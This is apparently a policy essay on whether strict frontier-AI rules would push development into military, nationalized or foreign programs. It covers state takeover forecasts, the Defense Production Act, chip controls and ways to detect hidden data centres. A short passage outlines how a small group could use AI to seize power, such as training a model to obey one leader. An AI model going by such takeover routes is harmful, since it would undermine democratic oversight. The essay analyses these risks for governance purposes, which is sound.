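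Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. If the reverse also holds, a government that saw its rival stop would have less reason to take in the rival's displaced laboratories, and s might be lower than critics of regulation expect. But the government could equally see a chance to get ahead, as Belrose predicted.

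Nobody has measured a leakage share for frontier AI, because no government has yet banned the work on safety grounds. After a ban, regulators could roughly estimate one by tracking chips, staff and large training runs. The risk per unit is much harder to measure. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so even the gain from r to r′ is a guess. Estimating q is harder still, because outsiders could not inspect the programs whose risk matters most.

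## Does the risk of displacement support nationalizing frontier AI?

The risk of displacement is a weak reason to nationalize frontier AI. If the concern is that strict rules would push development into a secret government program, nationalization would put it there directly. The better arguments for a state project concern espionage, foreign rivals and who should control a very powerful technology, and their strength doesn't depend on whether AI is regulated.

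People often conflate three claims: that the state will inevitably take over frontier AI, that it should, and that strict regulation would hasten the takeover. These claims don't fit together very well. If a takeover is inevitable, regulation cannot cause it. And someone who thinks regulation would hasten a takeover may see that as the best argument against regulating.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

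Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the United States will have some form of state project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He presents this main claim as a forecast, and writes that the project is inevitable but not guaranteed to be good.

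He expects AI progress to keep surprising officials until a frightening demonstration, such as a model that hacks critical systems by itself, convinces them that the technology will decide wars. Washington would then move very fast, as in early 2020, when Congress went within weeks from ignoring Covid to spending more than 10 percent of GDP on it. The government could work with the laboratories without owning them, either as the Pentagon works with Boeing or through a joint venture that they joined more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars.

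Some of this has happened. Anthropic's Mythos was roughly the kind of demonstration he described, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that a White House that had set out to free AI from government constraints was "preparing to become a gatekeeper". But the companies have not merged, and Congress has not approved anything close to trillions in spending. The forecast's deadline is the end of 2028.

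One objection to nationalization is that governments leave most technologies with military uses in private hands. Bombers need steel, electricity and computers, but no air force has had to take over those industries to keep its bombers secret, because it can guard the last few steps of production. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls most of their supply chain.

The case for nationalizing frontier AI depends heavily on how much work it takes to turn a general-purpose model into a weapon. If it takes a lot, the armed forces can buy ordinary models and keep only their own adaptations secret, which is roughly what the Pentagon plans to do when it trains copies on classified data. Otherwise, the model itself needs guarding. Mythos supports Aschenbrenner on this point, since it alarmed officials before anyone had adapted it for military use. But they responded by testing and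 restricting models rather than taking over Anthropic.

### Why some people want a takeover

Aschenbrenner also thinks a government project would be better than the alternatives, although he isn't confident that it would be competent. His main reason is that a private company probably cannot resist a full Chinese effort to steal its model weights, which he argues is enough on its own to justify the project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same case more bluntly. It asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory, and cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI."

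He also thinks that no chief executive should command what will be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon. He doubts that competing companies would slow down to solve safety problems, whereas a single project with a lead could use some of that lead to solve them. He rejects regulation as an alternative because it would be too slow when the situation was changing every week, and his argument for nationalization does not involve displacement.

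Aschenbrenner's forecast of a state takeover weakens the usual warning about displacement. If the state will take over anyway, a strict civilian law can change only when that happens and what condition the laboratories are in at the time. Aschenbrenner thinks an early takeover would be better than a late one because officials would have time to secure the laboratories. On his premises, a law that hastened the takeover would do some good.

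Others want public ownership for reasons mostly unrelated to war. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders propose taking over the two companies if investors lose faith in them. They argue that public models could serve democratic values instead of corporate profits. Senator Bernie Sanders, who also sponsors the superintelligence ban, announced a bill in June for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026). The government could own half of OpenAI this way without having to classify any of its work.

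### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued in 2024 that a consolidated Manhattan Project for AI was unlikely because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, their AI laboratories were closely integrated with the rest of their business, and American policymakers had favoured private competition since the 1980s. Cheng and Katzke expected the government to gain control gradually, through whichever measures seemed necessary to address its security concerns. They called this soft nationalization, and wrote that the line between regulation and nationalization would blur.

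Their preliminary list has thirteen sets of policy levers in four groups. The management group ranges from closer monitoring to joint projects with the state. Another group limits what a company may develop, whom it may serve, what it may release and how it may use its computing power. The security group covers staff vetting, control of research, cybersecurity and containment of dangerous models. The last group covers government shareholding and special taxes. Here is how some of the levers compare with what the US government has done since.

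| Lever | US government action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Classified testing and early access to new models, formally voluntary |
| Limits on customers | A ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models, since lifted; vetting of GPT-5.6's first customers |
| Limits on release | Reviews before launch, under an unpublished framework |
| Shareholding | Stakes in Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials; talks about stakes in AI companies |
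| Special taxes | Sanders's bill, which is not law |
| Limits on development | None |
| Direct management | None publicly known |

Cheng and Katzke's account has held up well. They predicted that without an international agreement the government would avoid slowing American development, and the 2026 restrictions applied to access and release, not to training. The government has gone furthest in taking stakes in companies outside the AI laboratories. It is now Intel's largest shareholder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). Two cabinet members had discussed different ideas for stakes in AI companies before the June export controls, according to Mueller's (2026) *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*.

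The White House presents its approach as cooperation. On September 29 it announced a "super intelligence" order and an accord with industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a member of the administration's task force on superintelligence, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

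One objection to Cheng and Katzke is that a government convinced superintelligence was near might nationalize the companies despite their high share prices and the country's free-market habits. They reply that Washington could control the companies without owning them. It could then get most of what it wanted, such as exclusive military uses and keeping the technology from China, while avoiding the legal trouble of nationalization.

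They also imagine displacement leading to state control. In one of their scenarios, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure hundreds of American researchers away with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, and Washington responds with modest new controls. These researchers leave for money, not because of regulation, but an exodus caused by strict rules could provoke a similar response.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

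An American president cannot simply seize an AI company. When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

The law that officials most often reach for is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with powers over prices and wages, labour disputes and consumer credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Three parts remain, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes:

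- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the act in its 2027 budget, including large sums for chemicals, minerals and missiles.
- Title VII includes general powers, such as arranging voluntary agreements among companies. President Biden used its information-gathering power in 2023 to make developers report on their largest models, an order that President Trump revoked in 2025.

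Title I of the Defense Production Act could compel an AI company. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president must first find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. This test fits chips better than models, which are less likely to be scarce because a company can copy them at almost no cost.

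When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February, Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) predicted a massive legal fight. Title I clearly lets the government make a company put government orders first for products it already sells. Nobody knows whether it also lets the government demand something the company refuses to sell. Anthropic could have argued that a model without its limits was a different product, and the Pentagon could have replied that it was the same product under different contract terms. The question never reached a court under this act, because Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

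That threat came before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. In early May, Axios reported that the White House was considering vetting models rather than commandeering them. Citing the New York Times, it said an executive order might create a formal government review, and that some officials wanted first access to new models without the power to block them. The Axios article does not mention the Defense Production Act. Lawfare examined whether a president could make such vetting compulsory. It shortlisted the act and two other laws, and found the other two easy to dismiss. Trump's June order avoided the question of legal authority by making the review voluntary.

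In November, Pentagon leaders considered invoking the act to pressure Nvidia's board into rehiring Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to a Washington Post report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. A Pentagon official denied it. The act gives the president no power over a company's personnel, but another official told the Washington Post that it could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work. If the report is right, officials value the act partly as a way to threaten companies.

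Most of the remaining powers will expire on December 11, 2026, under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding package that became law in September. They also lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. H.R. 7688, a House bill, would extend them to 2031 but let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit might not restrain a determined president, who can declare a national emergency himself. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by August.

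Congress would have to authorise and fund full nationalization. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes, and Bloomberg Government put Anthropic's value in February at $380 billion, more than a third of the annual defence budget. Much of a laboratory's knowledge is also tacit, as jhallard notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* The government could take the servers and the weights, but it would lose much of that knowledge if the researchers resigned.

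### Would strict rules hasten a takeover?

A strict law that exempted defence work could make a government takeover more likely, because a company whose only customer was the Pentagon would have little power to refuse its terms. A licensing regulator would also have detailed knowledge of the laboratories and powers to inspect them, which a later president might use for other purposes.

Strict civilian rules could also make state control less likely. If Aschenbrenner is right that frightening new abilities trigger state intervention, a law that slowed development would delay that intervention. Officials might also be less tempted to improvise with security laws, as they did in 2026, if a civilian regulator already had clear powers. One country's experience in one year cannot settle the question, but it does show that state control can grow gradually even without regulation.

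Part of the disagreement is about what counts as nationalization. If licensing counts as soft nationalization, strict regulation leads to nationalization by definition, but that doesn't show whether the work would become secret.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which Katzke later wrote with Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A government has reason to race only if it thinks that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that other governments know this. But then a rival that is falling behind has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it finishes. Racing also leaves the government less time to make sure it can control what it builds. And if it wins, it will hold powers over its own citizens that could destroy the liberal democracy it was racing to protect.

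Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each side would prefer that both hold back and races only because it fears the other will. People often assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Inspections and other ways of building trust can solve a trust dilemma.

This depends on leaders taking the danger seriously. A president who felt sure of controlling a superintelligence would still prefer to win alone, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Aschenbrenner would reply that a large American lead would leave time for caution, and that Washington could offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own projects. But a large lead might also frighten China into attacking.

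*Against Aschenbrenner* adds that calling AI a matter of national survival helps create the race that the speaker claims only to describe. Such rhetoric does seem to have that effect, though China's leaders presumably have their own reasons for wanting advanced AI. The worry about displacement is that a state project meant to keep American work under control could prompt a Chinese one, which American rules would not reach.

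### One project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, asked in 2024 whether the West should have a single AGI project. They weighed security, racing and power.

A single project would be easier to guard, since it would have fewer sites and staff and more help from intelligence agencies, but it would also attract more determined attacks. It would stop American companies from racing each other, though it might intensify the race with China. It would more clearly concentrate power, because several companies with comparable models can check one another, expose one another's mistakes and give customers alternatives, while a merged project would have no such rivals. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed centralizing, mainly for this reason.

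With Lukas Finnveden, they later described how a small group might use AI to seize power. A few people could replace soldiers and officials with AI, train a model to obey one leader, or keep the best AI for strategy and hacking to themselves. A merged state project makes the last of these easier, because nobody outside it would have equivalent AI.

Aschenbrenner uses the same fear to argue for state control. He thinks an executive whose company built superintelligence could overthrow the government, whereas constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. But he also notes that the company's employees could not stop such a coup because AI would have replaced most of them. A government that used enough AI would also have replaced most of its soldiers and officials, so the strongest check he cites on the state would weaken at about the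 same time as the check inside the company.

The original Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of it, as Bostrom points out, and Harry Truman learned about it only after he became president. Aschenbrenner agrees that a national AI project should not repeat this and suggests that the Senate confirm its senior officials.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

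In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes an alternative to nationalization that stays close to the present arrangement. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments all over the world could buy shares in them. The host government would promise not to nationalize them, but it could still ban unsafe products or halt a company's development until it met safety standards. Rivals such as China could own part of a company, perhaps up to 20 percent, which would give them a reason to protect it instead of racing against it.

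He argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude almost 96 percent of humanity from ownership. He estimates that global stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 1 means that one person owns everything. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal share. Both distributions are very unequal, and the comparison does not cover whether the project is safe.

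The proposal is attractive as a way to limit displacement because it keeps the work within reach of courts, shareholders and civilian regulators. However, one of its safeguards, spreading data centres across several countries to make the company harder to seize, would also make it easier for the company to continue a forbidden training run abroad. The American government showed less restraint in 2026, and it is hard to see why it would now promise never to take control.

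### Four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four possible futures for four dangers. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. "Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The last column is not from the paper and shows where displacement fits in each future.

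| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in | Where displacement falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid | Secret programs and countries that refuse to join |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High | The state absorbs private work; rivals continue abroad |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid | Little, since few rules restrict development |
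| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid | Hidden laboratories that rivals cannot find |

In the last scenario, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt one another's projects. These threats work only if countries can see the projects, so moving a laboratory underground would remove the deterrent that kept the peace.

The low risk ratings for a halt assume that it works. If a large share of the work reappeared in secret programs, the risk of losing control would not be low, and Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would be difficult to implement. They think light touch cannot last, because governments will step in as AI becomes strategically important. The four scenarios do not include the case critics of regulation fear most, a national ban that exempts the military. Under such a ban, the military would start with something close to light touch, which could drift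 towards a national project.

### Three uses of the displacement claim

Opponents of regulation cite the risk of displacement as a reason to leave companies alone. This is a fair objection to a national ban with a broad military exemption, but a poor one to disclosure laws. Anyone who thinks a state takeover is inevitable cannot consistently raise this objection.

Supporters of a state project can use the same claim to argue that the government should take over all frontier development, so that none is left to escape. In the break-even model, this sets the leakage share at 100 percent. If the state did as much work as the companies had done, total risk would fall only if each unit of work became safer in government hands. Better protection against theft might make it safer, but secrecy and haste might cancel that gain, and Aschenbrenner himself doubts that the government would be competent.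 A takeover would also not cover work in other countries.

The third use of the displacement argument is to support regulating the state as well. This follows most directly from the fear of a military escape route, because that route exists only if the rules exempt the armed forces. The armed forces could still use AI, but they would have to accept the same limits on developing dangerous models as everyone else. This is politically difficult because a government would have to enforce the limits on itself, possibly in secret, while a rival kept developing such models. Congress could pass such a rule for the Pentagon, but probably only if China accepted something similar, and together those rules would amount to most of the halt that Barnett and Scher describe.

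## How could rules be written to cover work that would otherwise move?

Legislators could write rules that bind government programs as well as companies, follow a developer wherever it trains, keep chips away from countries without similar rules, or apply in several countries at once. A national law can deal with military exemptions and American companies that rent machines abroad. Only an international agreement could stop a rival government's own program, and its main weakness would be in finding projects that a government has hidden.

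### The same duties for government programs

The simplest way to keep frontier work from moving into military programs is to drop the military exemption. A ministry that trained a frontier model would have to assess the risks, report incidents and protect the weights, as a company does, but its reports would go to reviewers with security clearances rather than the public. S. 4656, Senator Gillibrand's bill, would impose some of these duties on the Pentagon's contractors. Reviewers from outside the Pentagon would be more independent, but they would also need the power to stop work, which the safety board for nuclear weapons plants lacks.

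Congress could go further and require its own approval for some government uses of AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an essay prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, proposes that Congress name certain "Protected Use Cases" and ban the government from using AI in them by default. Candidates include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments inside the United States. To use a system for one of these purposes, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, its test results, who could operate it and which later changes they could make. Congress would negotiate and pass an ordinary law allowing that one system. Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and companies that wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

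The essay also warns that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse illegal orders. It adds that if a few AI systems did a whole department's work, their design would matter as much as the choice of the department's head, who already needs Senate confirmation.

At present a president can deploy a system, and Congress must pass a law to stop it, probably over a veto. Under the default ban, the system would stay illegal if Congress did nothing. The strongest objection is gridlock, because a divided Congress might block useful systems by failing to vote. The Institute for Law & AI replies that the alternative is to trust the executive branch to govern its own AI. It suggests a new congressional research office with secure computers, staff with security clearances, and separate teams for the majority and minority parties, but concedes that this is unlikely to wake Congress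 "from its current slumber".

The proposal has a larger gap on displacement. Congress would approve testing and development in advance, because agencies need a working prototype to show lawmakers. A classified program could therefore train a frontier model for years without a vote. The list of protected uses is also mostly domestic, so a model built to hack foreign networks might never need approval.

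Congress could close the gap by requiring its own approval for any government training run above a set amount of compute. It would have to judge each model before it existed, and more people would know about secret plans. A president might also claim that the commander in chief doesn't need permission. If a rival were known to be training a similar model, legislators would face great pressure to approve everything.

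### Duties that follow the developer

British copyright law depends on where the copying happens, but an AI rule could instead apply to the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that frontier AI rules should generally work this way. Its sample clause covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. A covered company would have duties covering its risky activities as a whole, including how it guards its algorithms, vets its staff and uses models in house. Those duties could range from regular disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive.

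One objection to rules triggered by a model's training compute is that developers can build powerful models below the threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used less than the 10²⁶ operations that would have triggered SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Companies could also dispute what counts toward the total, since it is unclear, for example, whether to include the compute used to generate artificial training data. Belrose predicted this kind of arbitrage in 2023, and a spending test would make it harder.

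Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger could cover work that would otherwise move, although they were not writing about displacement. A company that spends billions would still be covered if it rented machines in the Gulf or signed a contract with the Pentagon, provided legislators made clear that the rules apply regardless of location or customer. Legislators would also have to leave out anything like California's clause that lets a federal contract override the law. This would block the two easiest ways for an American company to avoid the rules, which are training remotely and changing customers.

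The drawback is friction with other governments. A company training a model for a European ministry might have to tell American regulators about work its customer wanted kept secret, and some ministries would avoid American suppliers for that reason.

A company might also divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. They add that bad-faith evasion would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

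They take more seriously the objection that the rule covers too little. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the largest companies would not be enough. Displacement could produce the same problem. Researchers who left a covered company to start a laboratory abroad with $300 million would fall below the threshold, and a government agency training its own model might not count as an "entity" at all. A mixed trigger could cover any developer that had trained one model above 10²⁶ operations or spent $100 million on compute for one. This would catch the smaller laboratory if the law could reach it, but it would bring back some of the arguments over how to measure compute.

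### Chip exports and market access

A country can also use its sales or purchases to influence other countries' rules. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Sanders introduced in March, would do this with chips. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House version followed on June 24 and went to the committees on energy and commerce and on foreign affairs, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Neither bill is law.

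The bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from losing their jobs to AI and sharing the industry's wealth. Those laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and let local communities reject them. Existing data centres could keep running, and the bill doesn't ban training models.

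On its own, this would push construction abroad, because chipmakers would sell to builders in other countries instead. So the bill would also bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without "comparable" laws. The ban would extend to resale between foreign countries and transfers within a country.

The export condition would apparently require a country to have rules comparable to the whole package, including its labour and climate provisions. A government with a strict AI safety law but no union-wage rule for data centres might not qualify. Probably no country would qualify when the bill took effect, so at first it would come close to banning all exports of American AI chips. A narrower bill could require only comparable safety rules.

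On its plain wording, the moratorium would cover military data centres, because it has no exemption for defence. It stops construction without specifying who is bound, which avoids the argument over whether the Pentagon is a "person".

The nearest precedent is a carbon border charge. The European Union charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon that foreign producers emitted, and deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid. Both this charge and the chip bill try to remove the benefit of moving, but the EU relies on its position as a buyer, while the chip bill relies on America's position as a supplier. The border charge gives credit for partial effort, so a country with a modest carbon price benefits from raising it a little. The chip bill sets a single test, and a country that met most of it would still get no chips.

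A market-access rule would be the AI equivalent of a border charge, letting a company sell a model in a country only if it had developed the model under equivalent rules. Britain has considered one for copyright. Such a rule would affect companies that need the country's customers, but not a foreign military model that nobody intended to sell there. Chip controls can slow that kind of project because even a secret laboratory needs hardware.

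The strongest objection to chip controls is that people evade them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, so a newer chip may count as several.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press reports alone point to nearly 300,000. Controls still limited what China had, but a government that wanted to host a displaced laboratory could apparently get enough chips to train some very large models.

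The controls might also become less effective over time. A country cut off from American chips has more reason to make its own, and friendly governments would resent losing access because their labour laws differed from America's.

### An agreement with no military exemption

Each of these national rules would leave a rival government free to continue. Among the kinds of pause Bostrom describes, an international prohibition comes closest to covering everyone, but it could keep work from moving into military programs only if it bound armies as well as companies.

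The most detailed recent plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. Scott Alexander summarises its main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them all into licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The agreement covers chips whoever owns them, so an army could not keep its own data centre outside it. Companies continue to train models under a shared capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at about the level of the best human experts and spend roughly a decade making AI safe.

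In the scenario, China agrees because it shares some of America's fears and because an enforced tie would suit the country that is behind. The plan makes the large assumption that the American government makes only good decisions, though the project describes the scenario as a recommendation and not a forecast. Equipment to check what happens inside the data centres would also take one or two years to develop.

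*Additional research for Plan A* reports an objection from Tom Davidson of Forethought. The plan restrains research but lets the world's stock of chips keep growing, so if the agreement collapsed, both governments would have far more compute to race with than when they signed it. Davidson calls this "dry tinder". Limiting the number of chips instead would reduce the danger and might be easier to enforce.

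### Finding a hidden project

An agreement between rivals depends on their ability to catch each other cheating. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this problem into monitoring the chips known to inspectors, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to be the hardest part, because the signs that reveal a data centre get weaker as it gets smaller.

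| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power use | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

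A program built by the researcher Joshua Clymer to spot data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. A constant load of 10 megawatts is noticeable in electricity records, but aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have one too. A government could also avoid these records by generating the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

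Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. If sites were deliberately hidden, inspectors could not rule out ones of 10,000 to 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000 figure for unhidden sites on a single open study, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in about eight years. Different published treaty proposals set their bans at each of these levels. One proposal would also monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, a threshold hundreds of times smaller than any cluster a satellite could pick out.

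Sales records help estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, though most of those chips probably belong to ordinary small buyers.

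The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could secretly keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures don't account for the chance that somebody later discovers the secret project, and the AI Futures Project stresses that they are uncertain.

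Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is reassuring only about the project's position relative to others. If 1.5 million H100s could all work on one training run, they would reach 10²⁷ operations in less than three weeks. The estimate of a decade depends on the hidden researchers progressing slowly because they have so little compute compared with everybody else. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* asks what would stop them from rediscovering the algorithms that the agreement suppressed.

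Human sources may be the best way to find a project that satellites miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible and ready to use within a year. Data centres also need many specialised parts besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking the suppliers of those parts who has bought them. Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites. They could also check the designs of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Spreading a forbidden project across many small sites would make it harder for satellites to find but would require more accomplices, any of whom might talk. A closed country may be able to keep them quiet, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme.

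After a discrepancy in the records is detected, someone still has to decide whether it is an error or a violation and then respond. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what the response should be.

### PauseAI's reply and the nuclear precedent

PauseAI's answer to the displacement claim is that the pause it wants is international. If every country with enough chips stopped, developers would have no permissive country to move to. Governments could enforce the pause by tracing chips, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

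This answer works well for new chips but less well for those already sold, some of which nobody can locate. The smuggling figures are weaker evidence against PauseAI than they seem, because they describe a system in which the seller's government loses track of most chips after export and the buyer's government doesn't want to help. An agreement that tracked every chip from the factory should do better. The answer also doesn't help a country that pauses alone, so it defends PauseAI's own proposal but not the bills now before Congress.

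Critics of an AI treaty point to the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and now have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq remained a member but ran a secret weapons program, which inspectors learned about after the 1991 Gulf War. Part of the program was at a site they had been visiting regularly. Critics argue that if the treaty could not stop poor and isolated countries from building bombs, an AI treaty will not stop rich countries from training models on hardware that any large business might own.

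Supporters of a treaty can read the same history more favorably. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built a few bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Nobody knows how many countries would have built weapons without that treaty, so we can't calculate a leakage share from this history, but the treaty does not look like a failure.

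The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a poor match for an agreement with no military exemption, because its own military exemptions are large. It lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons while they promise to negotiate disarmament. Under the standard inspection agreement, other members can take nuclear material out of inspection to fuel a submarine. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match because it binds every member's armed forces, though the Soviet Union broke it.

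Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A with the START treaties and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The Iran deal barely lasted two years. Alexander concludes that an AI agreement should aim to achieve its purpose within a decade or two because it may not last longer.

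### How much state power enforcement needs

As Belrose predicted, enforcement would get harder as hardware improved, because an agreement would have to forbid ever smaller clusters to have the same effect, perhaps eventually including a university's computers. At 100 H100-equivalents, inspectors would be looking for a level of electricity use that is normal for millions of commercial customers. They would need broad access to electricity records and the right to enter ordinary buildings, and some proposals would also monitor where AI researchers work. Astral Codex Ten accepts that completely stopping this technical progress might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and partly for that reason prefers an agreement that achieves its purpose sooner.

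One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario argued that limits on data centres would fail if researchers could still publish better algorithms. The commenter wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and make spreading it a crime. They cited American secrecy rules on radar and nuclear weapons as proof that such controls can work.

One reply was that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another was that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware, each could run it without the other finding out. This problem is closer to displacement, because research that is now fairly open would have become classified. The commenter answered that this would still be better than publishing the algorithm, but put the chance of human extinction within three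 years at 95 percent in that case.
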